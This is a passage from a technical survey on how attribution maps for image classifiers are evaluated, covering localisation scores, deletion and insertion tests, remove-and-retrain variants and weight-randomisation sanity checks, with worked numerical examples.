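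Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's lead is largely an artefact of the boxes. This is only partly established, because the energy fraction uses an outline instead of a box and also scores the whole map instead of its highest point. Scoring the same highest points against the outlines would separate the two effects. The fall from 1.00 to 0.60 also exaggerates the decline, since 0.60 is more than three times its random baseline and 1.00 is less than twice its own. Still, the energy fraction does change the order of the methods, with VarGrad equalling or beating Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

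A method can also do well on one score and badly on the other. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ has a pointing score of 0.49, which is worse than chance, but its energy fraction of 0.44 is well above chance. Its highest pixel often lies outside the box even though much of the map covers the object.

Grad-CAM does badly on linear attention by both measures. On EfficientViT-B2, its pointing score is below the random baseline, and its energy fraction, 0.27, is not far above the baseline for that measure. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information from the whole picture to every position, leaving Grad-CAM little spatial pattern to use. In 20 pictures, the strength of the final activations varied about half as much across positions as in Swin-B. The explanation is plausible, but both linear-attention networks belong to one family, and the eight networks also differ in size.

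Nishankar and colleagues tested whether a ranking of methods on one network holds on another by computing the rank correlation of the pointing scores for every pair of networks. The average was 0.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. Some of the disagreement is probably noise among near-ties. On MobileViT, for example, nine of the eleven methods score between 0.88 and 0.92. SmoothGrad had the best overall ranking across the eight networks, but it differed significantly only from the gradient method and input times gradient.

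The scores may be noisier than 1,000 pictures would suggest. All 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, such as 0.62 or 0.88. With 1,000 pictures, only about half the scores should be, but with 50 pictures they all would be. If each of those columns is based on 50 pictures, differences of several hundredths mean little. Grad-CAM's low energy fractions on linear attention do not depend on this.

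### Which scores survive rescaling

Min-max scaling does not move a map's highest point, so it cannot change the pointing game result. It can change the energy fraction because it subtracts the map's minimum, whereas multiplying by a constant alone would not. Taking absolute values can change both scores.

Suppose a picture has five pixels: a dog's nose, the dog's ear, a cat's face, grass and a wall. For the class "bulldog", RISE gives (0.36, 0.33, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31), and a method with signed contributions gives (4, 2, −5, 0, 0). The dog covers the first two pixels, so a flat map would have an energy fraction of 0.40.

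| Treatment before scoring | RISE: energy fraction | RISE: highest point | Signed map: energy fraction | Signed map: highest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | Nose | 6.00 | Nose |
| Min-max scaling | 0.90 | Nose | 0.62 | Nose |
| Positive values only | 0.43 | Nose | 1.00 | Nose |
| Absolute values | 0.43 | Nose | 0.55 | Cat's face |
| Absolute values, then min-max scaling | 0.90 | Nose | 0.55 | Cat's face |

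The unscaled RISE map scores only slightly higher than a flat one, because most of its total comes from the floor. Min-max scaling removes the floor and raises the energy fraction from 0.43 to 0.90, although the underlying result is the same. The unprocessed signed map gives an impossible "fraction" of 6, because the negative value nearly cancels the positive ones and leaves a total close to zero. The signed map scores perfectly if only its positive values are kept. With absolute values, the evidence against "bulldog" on the cat's face counts as evidence for it, and the map misses in the pointing game.

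Published comparisons differ on this step. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) applies min-max scaling before computing the energy fraction. *READ* (2026), which compares methods for video models, counts only positive values. Nishankar and colleagues use the combination in the last row. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses absolute values without rescaling for its pointing game. The choice between positive and absolute values does not affect Grad-CAM, whose maps have no negative values.

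Capping extreme values causes a different problem for the pointing game, because all the capped pixels tie for the highest value and the chosen point then depends on how the software breaks ties.

### When the evidence is not on the object

Annotators mark the ostrich, but the network may have recognised it by something else in the image. If it used the dry grass, a faithful map has its highest point on the grass and scores a miss. A method that ignored the network and outlined the most prominent object would score a hit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* criticises localisation scores for mixing up agreement with human annotation and agreement with the model in this way.

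In the paper that introduced the pointing game, Zhang and colleagues show a map for "sink" that highlights the faucet, and they count it as a failure. They explain that the two objects often occur together, so the network focuses on the faucet. If so, the map may have correctly shown what the network used to recognize the sink.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues found a similar problem in brain scans (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, 2026). They trained networks to distinguish three types of tumour, using 3,064 slices from 233 patients. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94 per cent, but Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the tumour in fewer than 13 per cent of cases. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in these scans can be predicted from other cues, such as which slice the radiologists selected. The pointing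 game therefore can't show whether the low score means that Grad-CAM failed or that the network used something other than the tumour.

Akter and colleagues also tried a training method that rewards a network when its Grad-CAM map turns or flips along with the picture. The pointing score rose from 27 to 36 per cent and the energy fraction from 0.11 to 0.18. On three tests that alter the picture, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The experiment used only one random seed, but it is a good reason not to treat a better localisation score as proof of a more faithful map.

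### Visually prominent features

A map can also highlight an object only because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a clue to the class. In another, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, which made it uninformative. A third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each set.

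The networks trained with the informative watermark used it. Their probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative. Clark and colleagues then made maps with DeConvNet, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of LRP, and divided the average importance inside the watermark area by the average over the whole picture.

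This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever training set the network was trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3 per cent. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, also marked the watermark strongly.

When the pixel encoding was reversed, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones, the pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. GradientSHAP and one version of LRP then assigned the bright watermark less importance than normal, but DeConvNet and the other version of LRP still assigned it high importance. Some of these methods therefore respond to the size of the pixel values, and others respond more to edges.

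Some of the high values on the watermark may have been correct. The performance of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had one, so the watermark did affect their output. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may also use those pixels to work out what lies underneath. The small difference between the informative and uninformative training sets is harder to justify, because networks trained on the informative set relied on the watermark as a clue, while those trained on the uninformative set had no reason to.

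Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, RISE or extremal perturbation, and they used only one type of convolutional network. They conclude that localisation scores may make methods look better than they are when the targets are prominent. Many objects in VOC, COCO and ImageNet are prominent in this way.

### What localisation scores can still detect

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) report localisation scores alongside deletion and insertion tests in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, although they accept that a map can be faithful without being well placed, and vice versa. Deletion and insertion tests don't assume that the evidence lies on the object, but they feed the network altered pictures unlike those it was trained on. Localisation scores use the original picture, so the two kinds of score have different weaknesses.

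Comparing several methods on the same network also helps show whether a low score is due to the method or to the network relying on the background. If EfficientViT-B2 relied on the background, all faithful methods should score badly on it. But occlusion, which hides patches and measures the change in output, scores 0.88. Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 is therefore more likely to be a failure of Grad-CAM than a sign that the network uses the background.

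Pictures with several classes make it harder to score well by finding whatever stands out. If a method produces the same map for "dog" and "cat", the map's highest point can hit only one of two separate animals. Guided backpropagation and DeConvNet, whose maps barely change with the class, score well below contrastive excitation backpropagation on TorchRay's difficult pictures. Their low pointing game scores reflect a real fault, which other experiments had found without using any boxes.

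The disconnected grids of Rao and colleagues go further by preventing the network from using the background in another cell. Every cell contains an object, so a map that followed visual prominence alone would put only about a quarter of its total attribution in the right cell.

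## Scoring maps by changing the image

Deletion and insertion tests score an attribution map without using the object's outline. They remove or add pixels in the map's order of importance and track the class probability. A map that marks the dry grass behind an ostrich can therefore score well if the network used the grass.

### The area under a short curve

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests in the RISE paper. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, starting with the most important. After each step it records the probability of the predicted class. If the map is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

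Suppose a picture has five equal areas: a dog's nose, the dog's ear, a cat's face, grass and a wall. A RISE map ranks the nose first, then the ear and the wall. A gradient map puts the wall first and the nose second, and ties the ear with the cat's face. The table gives invented probabilities for "bulldog" as the areas disappear.

| Order of removal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
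| RISE: nose, ear, wall, cat, grass | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Gradient: wall, nose, ear, cat, grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Gradient: wall, nose, cat, ear, grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

For the first row, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.65, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. They add up to 1.05, and each step covers a fifth of the picture, so the area is 0.21. The first two steps account for 86 per cent of it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first steps largely determine both scores. Some studies stop after 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), so their scores are not comparable with scores from full curves.

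### Order, ties and binary masks

Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so min-max scaling cannot change the score, but ties can.

The last two rows of the table come from the same gradient map and differ only in how the software breaks the tie between the ear and the cat's face, yet the score changes from 0.37 to 0.45. Ties are a much bigger problem for a binary mask. If a mask keeps 10 per cent of a 224 by 224 picture, about 5,000 pixels tie for the highest value and 45,000 for the lowest. Software that breaks ties by position would remove the region row by row from the top.

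Extremal perturbation masks are nearly binary, so tiny numerical differences can decide how pixels inside the region are ranked. Adding up masks of different sizes and blurring the total, as Fong and colleagues did for the pointing game, produces a usable ranking.

### Keeping an equal share of the picture

An equal-area test does not need the pixels within the region to be ranked. It keeps the same share of the picture for every method, say the top 10 per cent of pixels, fills the rest in the same way and compares the class scores.

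This gives extremal perturbation a built-in advantage. If the test uses the same area, blur and class score as the mask search, it measures the number that the method maximised for that picture. Scoring higher than other methods then shows that the search worked, but not that the region reflects how the network handles the unaltered picture. Replacing the hidden pixels with something other than that blur makes the test less circular, but the region may still benefit from being one connected patch, whereas the gradient method's top 10 per cent would be thousands of scattered pixels.

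RISE has a similar advantage in the deletion test, which sets pixels to zero as RISE's masks do. If a grey patch in the sky lowers the probability of "bird" only because the patch looks odd, RISE will mark the sky as important, and the deletion test will seem to confirm this because it creates the same odd patch.

With ResNet50 on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. The insertion scores were 0.727, 0.694 and 0.677, respectively. With VGG16, RISE beat LIME on deletion by only 0.003, about as much as RISE's own score varied between runs.

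The advantage depends on how the test is run. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score of seven methods on ImageNet, 0.50, but came fifth on deletion with 0.044. LRP tied for first on deletion with 0.014, but its insertion score of 0.28 was among the lowest. The survey replaced pixels with black, and fine-grained maps such as LRP's spread the black pixels across the picture. This probably disrupts the network faster than blacking out the large patches that RISE marks.

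Insertion scores are also higher for spread-out maps, because they restore useful secondary detail early. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes RISE's lead on insertion to this. The paper argues for the deletion test because its early steps stay close to the original picture. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's own method, HSIC attribution, leads on deletion.

The insertion results in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* are another reason for caution. Occlusion directly measures how hiding a patch affects the output, yet it scored lower than a random order in three of four settings. DeConvNet scored higher than the random order in all four, although its maps barely depend on the chosen class.

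Newer methods directly optimise the scores used to evaluate them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion. An earlier paper introduced both GreedyAS and the score it optimises, which is the smallest change to a chosen set of pixels that makes the network misclassify the picture. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argue that using this score to compare methods biases the result towards GreedyAS.

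### Pictures unlike any the network has seen

A picture with half its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data. If the class probability drops, the grey may have covered important evidence, or the network may be responding badly to an unfamiliar kind of picture.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it.

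### Retraining after removal

Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network for each set of altered pictures.

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger drop counts in the method's favour.

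Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They created 540 altered datasets, some with the top-ranked pixels removed and others with those pixels kept and others removed. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700.

The gradient method, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did no better. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than random. The methods scored almost the same on the variant that keeps the top pixels, which amounts to an equal-area test with retraining.

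Retraining can penalise a correct map because the new network may use different evidence from the old one. If the original network recognises a dog by its left eye, a correct map marks that eye. With the left eye removed, the new network can learn to use the right eye, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant evidence is gone.

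The ROAR paper's demonstration on artificial data shows a related problem. Only four of the 16 features carry information about the label. When the other 12 were removed first, as the worst possible ranking would do, the original model's accuracy quickly fell, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. The paper treats this as evidence for retraining. However, all 16 features also contain the same disturbance at different strengths. A model fitted to the data can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, so those 12 were useful to the original model. ROAR measures how much the remaining data reveal about the label, which is not always the same as what the original network used.

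ROAR also cannot score the map of a single picture, because accuracy is a property of a whole dataset.

### Better filling of removed pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with a constant fill. The shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If removing the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a grey patch on the left of one picture and on the right of another, a retrained network can still tell the pictures apart by the patch's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good map scores badly.

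They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. A network given only black-and-white masks of the removed pixels reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with one method's masks, compared with about 85 per cent for a network given the full pictures.

An alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the removed pixels harder to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each side neighbour and 1/12 for each corner neighbour. If the four side neighbours and the four corner neighbours each add up to 1.8, the new value is 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. Where neighbouring pixels are both missing, the software solves for their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

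Rong and colleagues compared eight methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. They removed the most important pixels first in one test and the least important first in another. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly in the first test and slowly in the second, so the two tests should rank the methods alike. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | ROAD's fill |
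|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD skips retraining because it hardly changed the ranking with this fill. This cut the time to score one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Consistency also improved greatly, but a correlation of 0.6 still leaves room for contradictory rankings, and agreement between two tests does not prove that either ranking is correct. Neighbour averages can only fill a large removed region, such as an extremal perturbation mask, with a smooth patch, which may still look unnatural.

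### The shape of the removed region

Smooth maps have an advantage even after retraining. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR on CIFAR-10 to test methods that Hooker and colleagues had not included. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, but smoothing the InputIBA maps removed most of the difference.

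Song, Cha and Seo (2023) examined this effect more closely in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. In the experiments reported in a 2026 version of the paper, they first removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species without using any attribution method. A retrained network reached 71 per cent accuracy when they removed half the pixels at random, but only 28 per cent when they removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither method of removal used any information about a network, so the gap comes entirely from the shape of the removed region.

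They then blurred real attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, without using the network again. The blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though many of the differences were small. Grad-CAM showed no clear gain in ROAR, probably because its maps are already coarse.

Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, but it can cancel noise, so some of the improvement in score may reflect a better map. The rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they contain no information about the network. Therefore, if a speckled gradient map and a smooth mask get different ROAR or ROAD scores, the difference is partly due to their shapes.

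### Rankings that change with the settings

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested how much the details of the scoring matter when the network is left unchanged. They used one convolutional network, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and four attribution methods, with an edge detector as a control. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time.

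When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first and filled them with the average colour, input times gradient did best. With random colours, DeepSHAP did best. Removing the least important pixels first roughly reversed the order, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, doing best and input times gradient coming last. The edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so its success shows a clear fault in the test. They explain that it gives low importance to large areas of even colour, and replacing these with the average colour causes little loss.

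The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance, was at most 0.48. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. A method with the best average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular picture.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network, and they present the results as proof only that such scores can be unreliable. They did not vary the size of the removed patches. Song and colleagues' test with random rectangles is better evidence that patch size matters, although it involved retraining.

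*Back to the Baseline* (2025) extends the finding about fills to larger networks. It scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet50. The fills were noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and fills that preserve some of the picture's frequencies. The deletion ranking depended heavily on the fill, both for ResNet50 and for a vision transformer.

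The paper shows that even a linear model has this problem. In such a model, replacing a pixel changes the score by the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and the fill. Suppose pixel A has weight 2 and value 1, and pixel B has weight 1 and value 1.5. With a fill of 0, replacing A lowers the score by 2 and replacing B lowers it by 1.5, so the best map ranks A first. With a fill of 0.8, the drops are 0.4 and 0.7, so the best map ranks B first. No single map is best under both fills, even though the model is completely known.

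### AttributionLab

Zhang and colleagues also checked the tests themselves on AttributionLab's hand-set networks, whose correct attribution is known. Designing the training data alone would not have been enough to know the correct attribution. In one of their experiments, a trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only objects near the edge of the picture, although they had designed the central objects to matter too.

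They built two versions of their main network, which counts coloured pixels. One ignores unfamiliar colours, and the other responds to them unpredictably. The second version imitates how a trained network may react to altered pictures. For each version, they ranked the attribution methods by their agreement with the correct answer and compared this ranking with those from three tests. The third test, Sensitivity-N, checks whether the total attribution of a set of pixels matches the change in output when those pixels are removed.

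| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

All three rank correlations are lower when unfamiliar colours disturb the network, which supports the objection to altered pictures. Insertion scores are then almost useless for judging which methods are correct. But insertion's correlation is only 0.42 even without the disturbance, so unfamiliar pictures are only part of the problem. The measure of correctness may also lower the correlation, because it uses the maps' values as well as their order. A map that ranks the pixels correctly but has a high minimum value, like those from RISE, would do well on insertion and badly on that measure.

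Sensitivity-N does best here, but a related score, faithfulness correlation, barely separated the methods in the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

Tests on the controlled networks also revealed faults in the methods. Extremal perturbation found most of the pixels that supported the class but included many that did not. Grad-CAM also found most of the supporting pixels, but enlarging its map blurred the edges. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the test when their fill matched the background colour (20 out of 255 in each channel) but failed when the fill was black, which looks nearly the same.

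Failures like these matter beyond the networks tested because the methods are supposed to work on any network of a suitable type. Passing is weaker evidence that a method will work on a trained classifier, because the main network counts pixels of exact colours and every relevant pixel matters equally, while a trained classifier responds to shapes and textures and much of its evidence is redundant. Zhang and colleagues also chose how the second version reacts to unfamiliar colours, so the correlation of 0.02 shows that insertion can fail badly but does not estimate how often it fails on a network such as ResNet50. They did not test transformers.

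## Testing whether a map depends on the model's weights

Deletion and insertion tests alter the picture, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the network in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, made a new map of the same picture and measured how much the map had changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the map stays the same, it cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

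### The test and its first results

The main version, called cascading randomisation, works from the top of the network down.

1. Make a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare the map from each step with the original.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. Their main network was an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, and they randomised it in 17 blocks. They also used two small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

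They scaled every map to lie between −1 and 1 and used four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, one on signed values and one on absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth compared the directions of edges in the two maps.

The gradient map changed substantially, and Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's did too. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even with every layer randomised. For an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, the guided maps from a trained network and a completely random one were almost identical. This fits the theory that guided backpropagation mostly reproduces the input image.

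The result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided maps did. One likely reason is that the SSIM windows were 5 pixels wide, while each cell of Inception v3's last grid is about 37 pixels wide. An enlarged Grad-CAM map is nearly flat over 5 pixels, so each window contains little pattern that could differ. Adebayo and colleagues checked that their measures give values near zero when a map is compared with random noise, but they used gradient-type maps, which have much finer detail.

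An untrained network can produce outlines because of how filters work. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is on. In an area of even colour, the ReLU is on at all nine positions or at none, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge, the ReLU can be on at some positions and off at others, so the gradient can change there. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may behave similarly.

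A companion test still trains the network, but with shuffled labels, so the network has to memorise its training pictures. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in this test too. The guided maps also changed visibly but still marked plausible parts of the digits.

### Opposite signs, identical heatmaps

Integrated gradients and input times gradient passed the test when the comparison used signed values and failed when it used absolute values. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but with absolute values the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized.

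Suppose five pixels make signed contributions to the "bulldog" score in a trained network, and in a randomised network their contributions have the opposite signs and are a hundredth of the size.

| | Dog's nose | Dog's ear | Cat's face | Grass | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, scaled | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
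| Randomised, scaled | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either map, scaled, absolute values | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation of the signed maps is −1, so what counts for the dog in one map counts against it in the other. Dividing each map by its largest absolute value removes the difference in size. Taking absolute values then removes the difference in sign, and the correlation becomes 1. A method that produced these maps would fail the test even though it reacted strongly to the loss of the trained weights.

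Scaling alone cannot change a rank correlation, but it can change SSIM, which uses the values themselves.

### The reply about signs and black pixels

The 2018 paper includes signed comparisons partly because of an objection to an earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had compared only absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised the objection in *A Note about*, where they repeated the test on pictures of handwritten digits using integrated gradients, a method they had helped to invent. When they kept the signs, the correlation between maps from the trained and randomised networks fell to 0.

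They also found that black pixels inflated the original result. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from a baseline, here a black picture, so black pixels got exactly zero whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical digit picture is black. Suppose a picture has ten pixels, eight of them black, and two networks both rank the black pixels last but rank the other two in opposite order. The rank correlation is still 0.98, because the eight black pixels are tied at zero in both maps.

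When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation fell to about 0.4. It could hardly have fallen further, because multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.42. Bright pixels tend to get large values with either set.

The same choices affect the heatmaps. With separate colours for positive and negative values, the trained network's maps followed whole strokes of a digit, while the randomised maps were disjointed. The total attribution also fell towards zero as more layers became random, but min-max scaling hid this.

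This is a good defence of the numbers that integrated gradients produces, at least for digits. It doesn't defend the usual heatmaps, because Captum shows absolute values by default, so a user would still see much the same picture from either network. Sundararajan and Taly say that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

### Removing the multiplication by the input

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input. On an Inception network, omitting the multiplication almost halved the SSIM between original and randomised maps. From the third randomised layer onwards, the maps made without it looked random, while the ordinary maps still showed the object. Rank correlation was near zero for both versions once the last layer was randomised,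 so ordinary integrated gradients passes the test by rank correlation but fails it by SSIM.

Without the multiplication, integrated gradients passed the test, but guided backpropagation still failed. The drawback is that the integrated gradients values no longer add up to the change in the class score.

The multiplication mattered much less for text. With a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, both versions gave maps unlike the originals after its weights were randomised. Such a model receives each word as a long list of numbers. Kokhlikyan and colleagues add up the attributions over that list, which cancels out most of the input's pattern.

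### Changing the task

In many test pictures, the object is the only thing to highlight. In an extreme case, such as a digit on a black background, a map of the digit could be reasonable for both a trained and an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the right map differs from a picture of the object.

In one task, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture joined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy. Its gradient and guided maps both highlighted only the espresso, whereas maps from a random network covered both photographs. Both methods passed on these tasks, so the gap between them disappeared.

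Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and gave no similarity scores, so their result is evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but not that it depends on them as much as the gradient does. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that guided maps barely depend on the chosen class, because which ReLUs are on depends on the weights but not on the class.

### Why noise scores well

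Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They prove that for SSIM, rank correlation and squared difference, unrelated noise gets the best expected score among maps whose values don't tend to move in opposite directions.

For example, suppose a method's map is a drawing of the picture plus noise, and randomising the network leaves the drawing unchanged but produces fresh noise. Without noise, the correlation between the maps before and after randomising is 1. If the noise has three times the variance of the drawing, the correlation is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. The noisy map appears far more sensitive to the weights, although the drawing, its only meaningful part, has not changed. Gradient maps are noisy in this way, which gives them an advantage over guided maps in this test.

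Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its pattern when weights are randomised. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random weights above them can't make the lake affect the output. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose a unit has two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as high as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time.

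Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so the map should not have changed much.

For comparison, they ran a different kind of test on three networks, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation test. This order is not necessarily right, because tests that alter pictures have their own biases. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods whose maps do.

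Binder and colleagues also changed the scaling, dividing by the square root of the average squared value instead of by the largest value. Dividing by the largest value suits display but makes every comparison depend on a single pixel. If 99 of 100 pixels have a value of 1 and the last has 10, it shrinks the 99 to 0.1. The new scaling shrinks them only to 0.71 and keeps zero at zero.

### Two revised tests

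Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). They had first presented both changes in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023).

The first, Smooth MPRT, randomises from the bottom layer up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps. In the example above, if the noise were independent in each copy, averaging would cut its variance from 3 to 0.06 and raise the correlation from 0.25 to 0.94. On VGG16 and ResNet-18, gradient-based methods got clearly worse scores, while the score for guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16, so noise accounts for a small part of the gap. The averaging also turns the gradient method into SmoothGrad, so the test no longer scores the map a user would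 see.

The second, Efficient MPRT, sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy of the histogram, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It then measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network is randomised. Entropy is highest when the values are spread evenly over the bins. If a trained network's map has 70 per cent of its values in one bin and 10 per cent in each of three others, its entropy is 0.94. If the randomised network's map has its values spread evenly over the four bins, its entropy is 1.39, a rise of 47 per cent.

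This revision moved guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad in the ranking. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and data, and in some settings a random map ranked above Grad-CAM. A histogram also ignores position. If a map's high values moved from the dog to the wall but its histogram stayed the same, its score would be 0. The sign-flipped map in the table above would also score 0, because its histogram is a mirror image of the original's.

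Hedström and colleagues checked the tests' reliability by adding small and large disturbances to see whether the scores responded sensibly. Each revision did better than the original test in 12 of 16 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. Every attribution method, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that changed to some degree when the weights were random, so all the methods passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

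### Extremal perturbation and random masks

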